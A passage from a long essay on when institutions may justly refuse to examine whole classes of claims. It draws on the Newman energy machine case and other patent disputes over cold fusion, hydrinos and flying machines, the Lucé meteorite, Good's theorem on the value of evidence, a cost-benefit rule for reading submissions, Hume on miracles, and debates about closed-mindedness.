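The commutator connected and disconnected the batteries 24 times in each turn of the magnet, so the current came in pulses with very sharp spikes. Many ordinary instruments cannot measure such a current accurately.

Suppose a 100-volt battery feeds a 100-ohm resistor for one hundredth of the time. While the switch is closed, the current is 1 ampere and the power is 100 watts, so on average the battery supplies 1 watt and the resistor gives off 1 watt. Someone who reads only the peaks on an oscilloscope will report an output of 100 watts. An ammeter that cannot register more than 0.1 ampere at any moment will show a tenth of the true average current, so the battery will seem to supply only 0.1 watt. If the person using that ammeter then measures the resistor's heat correctly, the circuit will seem to produce ten times as much energy as it uses.

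The peaks in this example are ten times the root-mean-square current (the steady current that would produce the same heat). Hebner and colleagues found ratios of up to about ten in Newman's machine. They also found signs that the spikes overloaded their wattmeter on its more sensitive settings, so they filtered out the spikes and measured the power the filter removed, which was less than 3 per cent of the input. Leaving that power out made the machine look slightly more efficient than it was.

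Nobody has established which mistakes Newman's supporters made, but an input reading that missed part of the current would explain much of what they saw. The batteries may also have misled them, because a dry battery too weak to drive an ordinary motor still holds some energy and recovers a little when it rests. The machine at the Bureau drew only about 5 thousandths of an ampere on the 800-volt pack. An alkaline nine-volt battery can supply that for roughly a hundred hours, so it was unremarkable that the machine ran for hours without an obvious loss of charge. On two occasions the witnesses saw "recharged" batteries drive an ordinary motor for longer than they had the first time. That is harder to explain by rest alone, but the witnesses had few measurements to support their accounts.

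These doubts about meters and batteries would not have applied if the machine had run on its own output with the batteries disconnected. In the judge's detailed account of the trial, no witness reported seeing it do this.

### Newman's objections

Newman neither attended nor testified at the trial in December 1986. His three witnesses were Hastings, a mechanical engineer who worked for the state of Mississippi, and a maintenance engineer from a New Orleans television station. All three had started as skeptics, and the two engineers had since invested money with Newman. The judge did not think the witnesses were lying.

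Newman's lawyer objected that the Bureau had grounded the machine and filtered out the spikes, although Newman's diagrams showed neither grounds nor filters. According to Hastings, these "back spikes" were the largest part of the extra output and might be recharging the batteries. The judge called the attempts to discredit the tests "specious". Newman had grounded the machine himself, and he had not objected when the test plan showed the ground connection and where the Bureau would measure the output. He had also insisted on the right to have observers at the tests, but sent nobody in three months. His application did not mention the spikes, and it said that current getting back into the battery did damage.

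These answers are mostly about Newman's conduct. The Bureau's report gives better answers, based on the physics, though the judge made little use of them. Because the battery voltage was nearly constant, the input power had to be close to the voltage multiplied by the average current, and Hebner and colleagues checked that it was. Filtering out brief spikes does not change the average current, so this check would have shown if the spikes were carrying much charge back to the batteries. The engineers also confirmed the direction of flow by connecting a plain resistor in place of the machine, and in both cases net power flowed out of the batteries.

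Hastings also wanted to count the heat of the coil and the friction in the bearings as output. The Bureau did not measure these, so strictly speaking it did not test his version of the claim. But by that definition every ordinary motor is 100 per cent efficient, because all the energy it takes in ends up as either work or heat. In one of his patent claims, Newman said the device would produce more useful energy "for use outside of the device" than went into it, and the Bureau tested that claim.

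Newman also complained that the Bureau had built its own instruments, so nobody else could repeat its work. The Bureau had built the attenuator and one of the wattmeters, but the other wattmeter was a commercial model that the engineers had modified, and the two gave about the same readings. When the engineers fed a known signal through all the measuring systems at once, the results differed by less than 1 per cent.

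### Was theory enough for the courts?

The judge ruled against Newman in February 1988, on the grounds that the machine did not do what he claimed and that he had not described how to make one that did. Newman appealed, arguing that the judge should have accepted Schuyler's findings and that the test had been unfair. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him in *Newman v. Quigg* in July 1989. Judge Pauline Newman, who was not related to him, wrote the panel's opinion.

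She wrote that the laws of thermodynamics "do not brook contradiction", but also that they do not require "closing of either the scientific or the judicial mind". A surprising result might have an explanation consistent with those laws, but the test had not confirmed the result, so there was nothing to explain. Newman's objection to grounding came too late, because he had seen the test plan and said nothing.

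So only the Board had treated theory as sufficient by itself. The courts treated the first law of thermodynamics as reason enough to set aside a favourable report by a former Commissioner of Patents and to demand better proof from Newman. They did not treat it as reason enough to end the case while he had a machine and witnesses, and the final judgment rested on measurements. An examiner still does not have to test every such machine, since the courts agreed that the office could reject an application for lack of proof.

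### What the test achieved

The test gave the patent office the factual evidence that Schuyler had found missing, and the office won with it. It also produced a public report that potential investors could read. The measuring took about three months. Most of the nine years were spent arguing about whether to test the machine, who should do it and on what terms, and then waiting for judgments. The dispute might have been several years shorter if the first examiner had accepted Newman's invitation in 1981, or if the office had arranged an independent test then. But Newman would have had to cooperate, and when the machine was finally tested he would not say where its output was.

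The judge inferred from this that Newman had known he would fail. That may be right, but someone who sincerely believed in the machine and expected the government to cheat could have behaved in much the same way. Newman called the Bureau's results part of "a conspiracy against me" and, according to Invention & Technology, planned to ask a court to have the test equipment tested. He kept promoting the machine after he lost his appeal in 1989, and the next year he brought out a sixth edition of his self-published book, *The Energy Machine of Joseph Newman* (1984). At 68 he was still denouncing scientists, and in a statement about his machine he explained why he had physically removed a heckler from a news conference.

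## Have such refusals ever shut out something true?

No quadrature that the Paris Academy turned away has proved correct, and Lindemann's theorem means that none ever will. No perpetual motion machine that a patent office rejected has turned out to work either. Thermodynamics makes that unsurprising, but the record also counts as evidence, because a patent office cannot stop a machine from running. An inventor with a working machine could keep the mechanism secret and sell the electricity without a patent, but nobody has done this in more than two centuries.

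A rule against quadratures could still have excluded good mathematics if the Academy had judged papers by their titles. In 1913 the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan published a short paper called "Squaring the circle", which gave a neat construction based on the fraction 355/113. He knew the construction was only approximate. For a circle of 140,000 square miles, the side of the square would be about an inch too long.

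The record is harder to read for inventions that offices rejected as impossible without a theorem or a law of thermodynamics to cite.

### Cures for baldness and cancer

In *Patently Impossible* (2011), Sean Seymore, a chemist turned law professor, argues that American patent examiners and judges have been too quick to call things impossible. He thinks they sometimes put inventions that nobody can make yet, such as a way to regrow adult teeth, in the same category as alchemy or an electrified cage for improving extrasensory perception.

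His main example is baldness. In 1940 an appeal court upheld the patent office's rejection of a paste of bone marrow, clover oil and alcohol meant to regrow hair. The judges compared it to hundreds of concoctions that sellers had pressed on "a credulous public" and did not discuss its ingredients. In 1969 the same court rejected a treatment that combined electric current with an ointment containing extract of jaborandi, a Brazilian shrub. The applicant had statements from a doctor and 21 users, and medical writers had been reporting since the 1890s that a compound in jaborandi leaves could make hair grow. Ten years later the drug company Upjohn obtained a patent on growing hair with minoxidil. The patent office went on to grant hundreds of baldness patents, including at least one for a treatment with jaborandi.

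Patent claims for cancer treatments followed a similar course. In 1963 the court upheld the rejection of a serum made from cancerous tissue, partly because it feared that unscrupulous people would present a patent as a government endorsement. By 1980 it accepted that treating a specific cancer was not an incredible aim, and in 1995 its successor ruled that animal tests could be enough to show a cancer drug was useful.

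These cases show that whole fields became respectable, not that the rejected inventions worked. Seymore offers no evidence that the 1940 paste grew hair or that the 1963 serum treated cancer. Minoxidil is a different substance from both rejected hair treatments. The later jaborandi patent shows only that the patent office had changed its mind, because the office does not test treatments.

A better example, from one of Seymore's footnotes, is an examiner's rejection of a claim to a drug for inducing remission in myeloid leukaemia. The inventor won in 1959, after two earlier appeals, and by then the evidence included approval by the Food and Drug Administration and an endorsement from the American Medical Association. The refusal was wrong, though the office's own appeal board corrected it. The applicants in the 1980 and 1995 cases also won on appeal.

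Nobody knows how many others gave up. A wrongly rejected drug may never be shown to work, because a company has little reason to pay for trials of something it cannot protect. Seymore thinks a number of good inventions probably disappeared this way. That is plausible, but the baldness and cancer cases don't include an example.

He is more convincing about delay. Examiners judge what is credible by what scientists accept, and scientists can be slow to accept new findings. In 1900 the chemist Moses Gomberg described a molecule in which a carbon atom had three bonds, when textbooks said that carbon always formed four. Chemists took decades to accept the explanation. Examiners are not active researchers, so they tend to hear of such changes even later. By then it may be too late to apply again, because an inventor normally has only a year after publishing an idea to file in the United States.

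Seymore would abolish the operability requirement and rely on enablement. Examiners would look above all for working examples, meaning experiments the inventor has carried out and described in detail. As an example, he imagines an applicant who claims to turn antimony into gold by heating it, a story based on a real application from 1897. The examiner asks where the antimony came from and how pure it was. The applicant used a cheap industrial grade that is 10 per cent gold by weight and recovered less gold than it contained at the start, so the examiner can reject the claim without mentioning alchemy.

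An inventor would learn more from that reply than from the word "impossible". But the reply works only because the error is visible on paper. In Newman's case, the likely mistakes were in the meter readings, and an examiner could not have found them by reading the application. The best reason to distrust those readings was the conservation of energy, and Seymore's method would make the examiner set it aside.

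### Cold fusion in the American courts

In 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and they attributed the heat to nuclear fusion. Fusion conserves energy, so their claim did not involve perpetual motion, but it was very hard to reconcile with nuclear physics. Hydrogen nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at temperatures of millions of degrees. Ordinary fusion of heavy hydrogen would also release nearly a trillion neutrons a second for each watt of heat, enough to kill anyone working beside the apparatus within hours.

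Mitchell Swartz applied for a patent on a cold fusion process in September 1991. According to the Federal Circuit's *In Re Mitchell R. Swartz* (2000), the patent office supported its rejection with several publications showing that cold fusion results were irreproducible. The court held that this gave a skilled person reasonable doubt, so Swartz had to supply convincing evidence, and he had not. He also argued that his process was not cold fusion, but he had called it that throughout.

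The office therefore relied on failed experiments and did not have to show that cold fusion was impossible. A rule that fusion cannot happen at low temperatures would have been false. In 1956 physicists at Berkeley saw hydrogen nuclei fuse in a tank of liquid hydrogen, far below room temperature, with the help of muons, which are short-lived particles like heavy electrons. This is no use as a power source because making the muons takes more energy than the fusion releases.

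The court has not changed its position. It rejected another cold fusion application in December 2004, as Crouch (2004) reported in *Federal Circuit Rejects Professor's Attempt to Patent Cold Fusion Technique*. In 2018 it upheld the dismissal of Swartz's lawsuit over six further applications, according to Beise (2018) in *Patent case*. In 2019 a group of laboratories that Google had paid to re-examine cold fusion reported no evidence of the effect.

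### BlackLight Power's hydrogen

BlackLight Power, an American company founded by Randell Mills, proposed a different source of energy. In standard physics, the electron in a hydrogen atom has a lowest possible energy. Mills said the electron could drop below that level, moving closer to the nucleus and releasing energy. He called the shrunken atom a hydrino, and the company applied for British patents on a plasma reactor and a laser that depended on hydrinos.

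The hearing officer asked why ordinary hydrogen doesn't fall into a lower state by itself if one is available. He also looked through 116 papers. Mills was not involved in 37 of them, and 15 of those contained experiments, though most of the 15 still had some connection with the company. In most cases the experimenters found heat that they could not easily explain, but they generally did not conclude that hydrinos had produced it. The officer refused both applications in April 2008 because he did not think the theory was more likely than not to be true.

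BlackLight's lawyer conceded that, on this evidence, the theory was probably wrong, but appealed, arguing that the officer's test was too strict. In *Blacklight Power Inc v The Comptroller-General of Patents* (2008), the Patents Court judge agreed that the officer should also have asked whether the theory had a reasonable prospect of success at trial. The judge reasoned that a mistaken refusal is final, whereas a court can revoke a patent that the office should not have granted.

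The case went back to the same officer, who found no reasonable prospect and refused the applications again, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *BlackLight Power Inc* (2009). The company, now called Brilliant Light Power, has promised commercial generators several times since, but had not brought one to market by the mid-2020s.

British judges still use the test. The Patents Court's *Nicholas Klemz v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) concerned an electromagnetic invention that the patent office had refused partly because it conflicted with the conservation of momentum. The Solicitors Journal's *Court dismisses appeal in patent application dispute* reports that the judge dismissed the appeal. Neither decision has proved wrong so far, but the case against hydrinos was a judgment about evidence, so new experiments could in principle have changed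 it.

### Did the American office demand models of flying machines?

There is good evidence that the US Patent Office for a while treated flying machines as it treats perpetual motion, refusing to grant a patent without a working model. People who distrust experts like to cite this example.

In 1885 a patent examiner told a Washington newspaper that the patent office no longer issued patents on devices for human flight "because the thing is impossible". New England Aviation History's *Airships And Flying Machines* quotes the interview. An undated newspaper item, Aeronautics' *Inventors Barred Out*, reproduces what was practically a form letter to the attorneys of flying machine inventors. The letter said that the inventor's device could not rise without gas, and that the office would accept no evidence except a working model in which someone could take off and steer.

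At least one serious inventor received this treatment. Louis Pierre Mouillard, a Frenchman in Cairo who had studied vultures for years, had designed a glider, and the engineer Octave Chanute was helping him patent it in America. In a January letter in *1893 correspondence between Octave Chanute and Louis Pierre Mouillard*, Mouillard complained about the objection that "without a balloon the machine cannot rise". He had glided only 42 metres, with no witnesses. When asked for a model, he replied that one able to take off would need a pilot who already knew how to fly. He wanted the patent to protect his methods while somebody learned.

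He was right, and the office's principle was a poor one. Birds are heavier than air and rise without gas. No law of physics ruled out a flying machine, and the practical obstacles were control and the weight of engines.

But the demand was not a lasting rule. The office had patented W. F. Quinby's winged flying machine in 1869 (National Archives Foundation, *Patent Drawing for a Flying Machine*). Wood (2007) even says in *It doesn't have to work* that the office accepted flying machines towards the end of the century without asking whether they worked. On 18 May 1897 the office granted Chanute a patent on a glider, *Soaring Machine*, marked "No model". Mouillard, who died that September, received his patent the same day, more than four years after the office had asked for a model.

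The Wright brothers were able to apply for their patent, *Flying-Machine* (1906), in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight. It covered the system of control they had worked out on a glider. The examiner did not understand it at first and made them answer detailed questions, according to Air & Space's *Wright Brothers' Long-Lost Patent Gets a Private Family Viewing*. So the popular story is true of some applications in the 1880s and 1890s, and the harm found in the records is delay.

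The office also turned down at least one flying machine for good reason. In 1888 it refused a patent to Arthur de Bausset, who wanted to build a huge metal airship and make it float by pumping out the air. A steel sphere thin enough to float this way would buckle under less than 1 per cent of normal air pressure.

The demand for models of perpetual motion machines lasted much longer. It is at least a century older than Seymore's article, which suggests that it probably began with Newman's case. In 1891 the Daily Independent's *Perpetual Motion Patents* described how the office used to take a first fee of fifteen dollars from these inventors and then write to ask for a model, which never came. In 1911 the Commissioner went further, according to Scientific American's *The Inventor's Department* (1911), and told clerks to hold every perpetual motion application as incomplete until a model arrived,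 and to treat it as abandoned after a year. No examiner would consider an application until the model came, though the inventor could recover the fee. That was closer to the Paris Academy's rule than anything American examiners do now. People eventually built gliders and aeroplanes that met the office's demand, but nobody has met it with a perpetual motion machine.

### Patents on things that cannot work

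The office has made the opposite mistake too. In March 2002 it granted Thomas Bearden and four others a patent on a "motionless electromagnetic generator", a set of coils around a permanent magnet. The description reports more power coming out than going in and attributes the surplus to energy from the magnet and its surroundings. But even a very strong magnet of 100 cubic centimetres stores only about 20 joules, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for two seconds.

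In November 2005 the office granted Boris Volfson a patent on a spacecraft that would move by using a superconducting shell to change the space around it. The craft would expel nothing, which is hard to reconcile with conservation of momentum.

The American patent office once approved even a hydrino application, granting BlackLight a patent in February 2000. It was due to issue a second patent later that month, but a senior official noticed and withdrew it after the company had paid the final fee. The courts upheld the withdrawal in 2002.

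A patent on a machine that cannot work does not stop anyone from making a working one. The risk is to investors, many of whom believe, as Seymore notes, that the government only patents inventions that work.

### A stone that fell on Lucé

Reading a submission carefully does not guarantee the right answer. In September 1768, people working in the fields near Lucé, in north-western France, heard a loud bang and saw a stone fall from the sky. A local priest, the abbé Bachelay, sent a piece of it to the Paris Academy, which appointed three commissioners, including the young Antoine Lavoisier, later the most famous chemist in Europe.

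They did a proper chemical analysis and found iron, sulphur and a larger amount of stony material. They concluded that the stone was a common kind of sandstone containing pyrite, that it had been lying on the ground all along, and that lightning had struck it and melted the surface into a thin black crust. It was actually a meteorite, and the crust had formed as it came through the air. French scholars generally accepted that stones fall from the sky only after some 3,000 of them landed around L'Aigle in April 1803 and the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to collect the evidence.

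The Academy had no rule against examining such stones, and its commissioners examined one. They went wrong because they started from the belief that stones do not fall from the sky, so they favored lightning as the explanation over what the witnesses said. No law of nature supported that belief. Nobody yet had a good explanation of where such stones could come from, and the commissioners treated that gap as a reason to disbelieve.

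### How wide the refused class is

In all the clear mistakes, people refused to examine claims about a whole subject, such as cancer drugs, flying machines or stones from the sky. A subject can include ideas that nobody has thought of yet, so past failures are weak evidence about the next attempt. Circle-squaring and perpetual motion are different because each is defined as doing what a theorem or physical law rules out, so any submission that really fits the definition is false.

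Whether a rule shuts out something true can depend on its exact wording. Seymore calls alchemy perhaps the best example of a quest that conflicts with the laws of nature. As he also mentions, Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen in 1919, and physicists have since made tiny amounts of gold from other elements in particle accelerators. A rule against making gold from other metals would therefore be wrong, but a rule against making it by heating or mixing chemicals would be safe, because ordinary heat and chemistry rearrange electrons without changing the nucleus.

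Narrow rules are easy to evade. Newman said that his machine converted mass into energy, Bearden's patent described a device that drew energy from its surroundings, and Mills proposed a new state of hydrogen. None of them admitted to making energy from nothing, so an examiner could not reject their claims simply by calling them perpetual motion, and had to address their explanations too. That takes more work and judgement, and the patent office does not always get it right.

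## When is a blanket refusal justified?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. An academy with a standing refusal rejects evidence without looking at it, so Good's theorem looks like an argument against every such rule.

### What Good proved

The idea is older than Good's paper. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces it to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and to a 1931 article by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. In one of her examples, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town to take pictures that need fine weather. Suppose the trip would earn 10 crowns on a fine day and lose 6 on a wet one, and the chances are even. Going earns 2 crowns on average and staying at home earns nothing, so the photographer should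 go. A free and perfectly accurate forecast raises the average to 5, because the photographer can stay at home on a wet day. A worthless forecast leaves the average at 2. No free forecast can lower it, because the photographer can ignore the forecast.

Good's proof works the same way for any number of choices. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility when the observation comes out as k. To calculate it, take each hypothesis, multiply its probability by the probability of k under that hypothesis and by the utility of the act, and add up the results. Then compare:

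- choosing without looking: the largest value, over all acts j, of f(j, 1) + f(j, 2) + …
- looking first: the largest f(j, 1), plus the largest f(j, 2), plus …

Someone who reads before acting can choose the best act for each possible finding, instead of one act for all of them. Leaving aside the effort of reading, their expected utility can't be lower than if they hadn't read, and it is the same only if one act is best whatever they find. In that case there is no reason to read even if it takes no effort, which will matter for theorems such as Lindemann's.

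### Where the theorem stops applying

Good claimed only that people should look "provided that the cost is negligible". Wheeler writes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that people who apply probability theory to decisions usually hold that all apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. For an academy the cost is obvious, since Clairaut could have spent the time he gave to Basselin on his own work.

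Whether the danger of being fooled justifies a blanket refusal depends on how examiners weigh evidence. Suppose an examiner knows that one false proof in a hundred will look correct, and allows for this when deciding what to believe. If reading took no time or money, it still wouldn't hurt that examiner on average. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's result to people who are unsure of the evidence itself, as long as they revise their beliefs by a certain rule. So uncertain evidence does no harm on average if the reader gives it the right weight. The theorem doesn't hold for readers who give it too much weight, as 's Gravesande did when he inspected Orffyreus's wheel and found no trick.

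Good also assumed that the decision-maker's actions do not change how likely each possibility is. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that extra information can lower expected utility when this assumption fails, which can happen when other people respond strategically. An academy that promises to examine every quadrature gives people a reason to send more of them. An inventor who knows that witnesses are not allowed to open the machine can design a trick that relies on that restriction.

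Philosophers also dispute the theorem on more technical grounds. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false", and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that it may be false. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not hold for people who can give only a range of probabilities rather than a single number. But even an examiner who accepts the theorem has limited time and can make mistakes.

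### The cost-benefit rule for one memoir

Both problems fit into a simple rule. Examine a submission if

p × r × V > c + (1 − p) × f × L

Here p is the chance that the claim is true, r is the chance that the examiner would recognise a true claim, and V is the value that would be lost if nobody examined it. Three terms weigh against examining the claim: c is the effort of reading it, f is the chance that the examiner would wrongly accept a false claim, and L is the damage this would do. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) applies similar reasoning to a computer program that must decide whether to act at once or keep checking a proof.

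Suppose the academy received a memoir on the quadrature in 1775. In this example, the numbers are invented and measured in days of an academician's work. A true quadrature would be worth 10,000 days, the commissioner would recognise it nine times in ten, and the report would take 2 days. The commissioner would accept a false quadrature once in a thousand times, and the academy would then lose 100 days to embarrassment and correction, which adds a tenth of a day to the expected loss. The academy should then read the memoir only if its chance of being right is better than about 1 in 4,300.

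As a rough estimate of that chance, suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a construction existed at all and, if it did, a 1 in 1,000 chance that this author had found it. Together, those make one in a million. Reading the memoir would take more than two days, for an expected gain of 0.009 days, or about four minutes of an eight-hour day.

Examining 300 memoirs would take 630 days, but the expected gain would be only about 2.4 days. This is slightly less than 300 times the gain from one memoir, because a second correct quadrature would add nothing to the first. If no construction exists, all 300 memoirs are wrong, and reading more of them can't improve the odds of finding a correct one.

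If a commissioner can check the author's value of π against Nicole's tables in ten minutes, the odds needed to make reading worthwhile fall considerably, to about 1 in 430,000. Odds of one in a million are still too low, but a slightly more hopeful academician could reasonably have thought reading worthwhile.

The 1-in-1,000 chance that a construction existed came from mathematical opinion and could not have been estimated from the Academy's files. Laplace, who examined one of the last quadratures before the ban, published a rule in 1774 for estimating a chance from past results alone. Under this rule, after n failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1 in n + 2 chance of success. For 300 failed memoirs this gives 1 in 302, well above the 1 in 4,300 at which reading becomes worthwhile. If the Academy had relied only on its record, it should have kept reading until it had about 4,300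 failures, which would have taken more than a thousand years at the old rate. It could stop in 1775 because its members also had mathematical reasons, though unproved ones, to think that every attempt would fail.

### When the claimed value is enormous

The rule has a serious weakness, because the person who submits a claim can make V as large as they like. Suppose a working perpetual motion machine would be worth $100 trillion, and an office puts the chance that a given machine works at one in a billion. If examiners would recognise a working machine nine times in ten, examining it has an expected value of $90,000. That is far more than a few days of an examiner's time would cost, so the office should apparently test every machine. An inventor who says that the machine will also cure all disease can raise the figure without offering more evidence. Philosophers call such a demand "Pascal's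 mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet.

A common reply is to ignore chances below some threshold. The naturalist Buffon, the Academy's treasurer, proposed in 1777 treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. But the result depends on how someone groups the claims. If 300 independent inventions each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of working, Buffon's rule, applied to each separately, would exclude them all, although the chance that at least one worked would be about 1 in 67.

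Another reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. This is right when the inventor offers no evidence, because anyone can claim ten times the benefit whether or not the machine works. But it is not obvious that the probability should fall as fast as the value rises. A machine that produced 20 surplus watts would contradict physics just as much as one that produced 200, so the conflict with physics can't make the larger machine ten times less likely.

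Offices can also compare claims with each other. A new battery with a 1 in 100 chance of being worth $1 billion has an expected value of $10 million, so an examiner should consider it before the claim of an inventor who promises $100 trillion. But by the same reasoning, an inventor who promises a thousand times as much would come before the battery.

For perpetual motion, a better answer is to include in V only what would be lost without an examination. An inventor whose machine works can run it and sell the power, so the world would not lose $100 trillion because an examiner declined to look. It would lose only the value of having the machine sooner, which is perhaps very little. This answer depends on the claim, and it would not justify ignoring a true warning that a dam was about to burst.

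The probability may also be much lower than one in a billion, but nobody can say how much lower. The statistical odds against a perpetual motion machine of the second kind hold only if physicists understand heat correctly. Any realistic estimate has to include the chance that they have made a mistake and that this inventor has found it.

### Hume on witnesses to the impossible

David Hume gave the classic argument for distrusting reports that conflict with a law of nature. In his 1748 essay on miracles, he observed that uniform experience supports the laws of nature, but experience also shows that witnesses lie and make mistakes. He concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be even more miraculous.

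To put Hume's argument into numbers, suppose the odds against a machine working are a billion to one, and that a witness would report success 99 times in 100 if it worked and once in 100 if it didn't. Each report of success then multiplies the odds that the machine works by 99. After three reports the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against it, but after five they are more than 9 to 1 in its favour. Testimony can therefore overcome very long odds if the witnesses make their mistakes independently. Joseph Newman's many witnesses mostly watched the same kind of demonstration. If the same misleading meter reading convinced all of them, they counted for little more than one witness.

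Following this advice about weighing testimony means listening to the testimony first. But Hume also recommended something close to a standing refusal. He thought people lie about religious miracles so often that we should form a "general resolution, never to lend any attention" to reports of them.

One objection to this comes from Hume's own example of an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince had reasoned correctly, although his conclusion was wrong. He added that freezing was outside the prince's experience rather than contrary to it, since the prince had never seen water in a cold climate. But neither the prince nor the commissioners who decided that the stone at Lucé had not fallen from the sky could have known that this distinction applied to them. Someone who follows Hume needs a way to tell a tested law of nature from a mere lack of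 experience.

### The dogmatism paradox

In the early 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman discussed an argument that seems to justify ignoring evidence against anything one knows. A mathematician who knows that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass also knows that any argument to the contrary supports something false and must therefore be misleading. In Harman's words, "I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading." By this reasoning, the mathematician should ignore every claimed construction without reading it.

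The argument would work for any piece of knowledge, though it may sound reasonable for squaring the circle. A traveller who knows that a train leaves at six could dismiss as misleading a notice that it now leaves at half past. This is obviously foolish, which is why philosophers call the argument a paradox.

Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. After reading the notice, the traveller no longer knows when the train leaves, and so no longer knows that the notice is misleading. Harman's reply deals with evidence that someone has already seen. A standing refusal is harder for his reply to handle, because people adopt it to avoid seeing the evidence at all. A traveller who decided in advance never to look at notices would never lose the belief about the train.

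The traveller and the mathematician differ in how much new evidence should change their minds. One notice should be enough to change the traveller's mind, but one more claimed quadrature should not make the mathematician doubt Lindemann's theorem, which thousands of mathematicians have studied and a computer has checked. Even a mathematician who couldn't find the error should conclude that the memoir contained one. This is the case in which reading can be worthless under Good's theorem, because the same decision is best whatever the memoir contains.

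### Fantl and Battaly on closed minds

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024), Jeremy Fantl argues that open-mindedness is sometimes a mistake. He defines it as willingness to lose confidence in a belief if an argument against it seems compelling at every step and one can't find the flaw. In his view, people can know that something is true even when they can't answer an argument against it, as everyone knows that things move despite Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible. If they know it, they also know that the argument is misleading, and in ordinary situations that is a decisive reason to disregard it. Most philosophers try to avoid this conclusion, but Fantl accepts it and applies it to controversial subjects too, such as vaccines and the assassination of President Kennedy.

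Fantl distinguishes closed-mindedness from refusing to engage at all. Someone with no intention of changing their own view can still study an argument to help its author or an audience, as Jeaurat did for the circle-squarers. Fantl thinks such conversations tend to become deceptive or condescending, and that few people can manage them well. McCormick (2024) objects in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* that engaging with people whose claims one knows to be false can be more fruitful than Fantl allows. The Academy's archives support both views, since explanations did not stop Seguin but may have satisfied some people who wrote only once.

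Fantl's advice poses a deeper problem for institutions. It applies to people who *know*, and he admits that it is incomplete unless they can tell whether they know. People who are confidently wrong will also believe that they know. The patent examiner who said in 1885 that human flight was impossible could have made the same argument as Fantl.

Heather Battaly also thinks a refusal to engage can be justified, but for a different reason. In work published in 2018, she defines closed-mindedness as being unwilling or unable to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. She thinks it is usually a vice but can be a virtue in a hostile environment, where falsehoods are so common that engaging with them would make people lose true beliefs or waste their efforts. A commissioner with a pile of quadratures to examine might seem to be in such an environment.

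But people on both sides of a dispute can think they are in a hostile environment. If Papion de Tours had been right that Montucla's history was a ruse, for example, he would have had good reason to ignore it. Battaly's argument works best for people who already have the truth, and Papion was sure he did. An academy therefore needs to justify a refusal with reasons that outsiders, including the person it turns away, can check, rather than just announcing that it knows better.

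### What makes a standing refusal fair

The cost-benefit rule suggests five such conditions.

A blanket refusal should rest on a theorem or a well-tested law that covers the whole class of submissions. Such a principle lowers the probability that a submission is correct even if it contains new ideas, whereas past failures are much weaker evidence against new ideas.

The class also has to be easy to recognise. Sorting submissions must take much less time than reading them, and must not exclude work of another kind, such as Cox's barometer clock or Ramanujan's approximate construction. A body could ask authors to sign a single sentence, for example that their machine runs without any outside source of energy, and refuse only those who sign, rather than sorting by title. This would not catch inventors who disguise their claims, but the body can examine their submissions in the ordinary way.

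A record of failure tests the principle behind a refusal. If the conservation of energy were wrong in a way inventors could exploit, some of their thousands of attempts should have revealed it. The record also shows whether submissions are frequent enough to justify a rule, since a journal that receives one claimed squaring of the circle every ten years might as well send it to a referee.

A blanket refusal should do little harm when it is wrong, and the harm should be reversible if possible. An inventor whose machine is refused examination can still run it, and a mathematician whose proof is refused can still publish elsewhere. A fire brigade can't stop answering calls from a street even if most of them are false alarms, because missing one real fire would do too much harm, and nobody could undo it.

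Finally, a body that refuses to examine a class of claims should still accept a demonstration that is easy to give if the claim is true. For perpetual motion, the American patent office can ask for a working model. The body should announce beforehand what it will count as success, so that the two sides don't spend years arguing about the terms, as Newman and the patent office did. The demonstration must also be hard to fake. If a fraud could pass it once in 100 times, passing it would be no stronger evidence than the word of one good witness. It must also suit the claim, unlike the model demanded of Mouillard.

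| Refused class | Principle that covers it | Easy to recognise | Record of failure | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Way back in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratures, Paris, 1775 | Likely but unproved | Usually | More than 300 memoirs | Low | None announced |
| Quadratures today | Lindemann's theorem | Yes, if the tools are stated | Centuries | None, since no claim is true | Hardly needed |
| Perpetual motion machines today | Laws of thermodynamics | Yes, unless disguised | Centuries | Low | Working model |
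| Flying machines, United States, about 1885–1893 | None | Yes | Long, but for particular designs | Delay for serious inventors | A model too demanding to build |

Some conditions matter more than others. If a theorem rules out a class of claims, a body can refuse to examine them without a long record of failed attempts, and it hardly needs a way to reopen the question. Permanently refusing a whole class of claims is hard to justify without any general principle, however tired the examiners are, but it may still be fair to limit how much of their time each person can take.

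### Rules that rest on workload alone

Theoretical computer science has its own circle-squarers in the people who send journals a steady supply of flawed proofs about P versus NP, the open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But editors can't refuse to examine these papers as the Academy refused to examine quadratures. Every claim to have squared the circle is false, whereas either P equals NP or it doesn't, so some of these papers reach the right answer even if their proofs fail. An editor who refused them all would also refuse a correct proof if one ever came.

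The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, therefore limits each author to one paper claiming to resolve P versus NP, or a related long-standing question, across three of its journals in any 24 months. Revised versions of rejected papers count too, unless the editor-in-chief invites them. Allender (2025), who edited one of the journals, writes in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* that referees for these papers were sometimes hard to find, so Allender often reviewed them personally. Apart from the limit, the papers went through the same process as any other submission.

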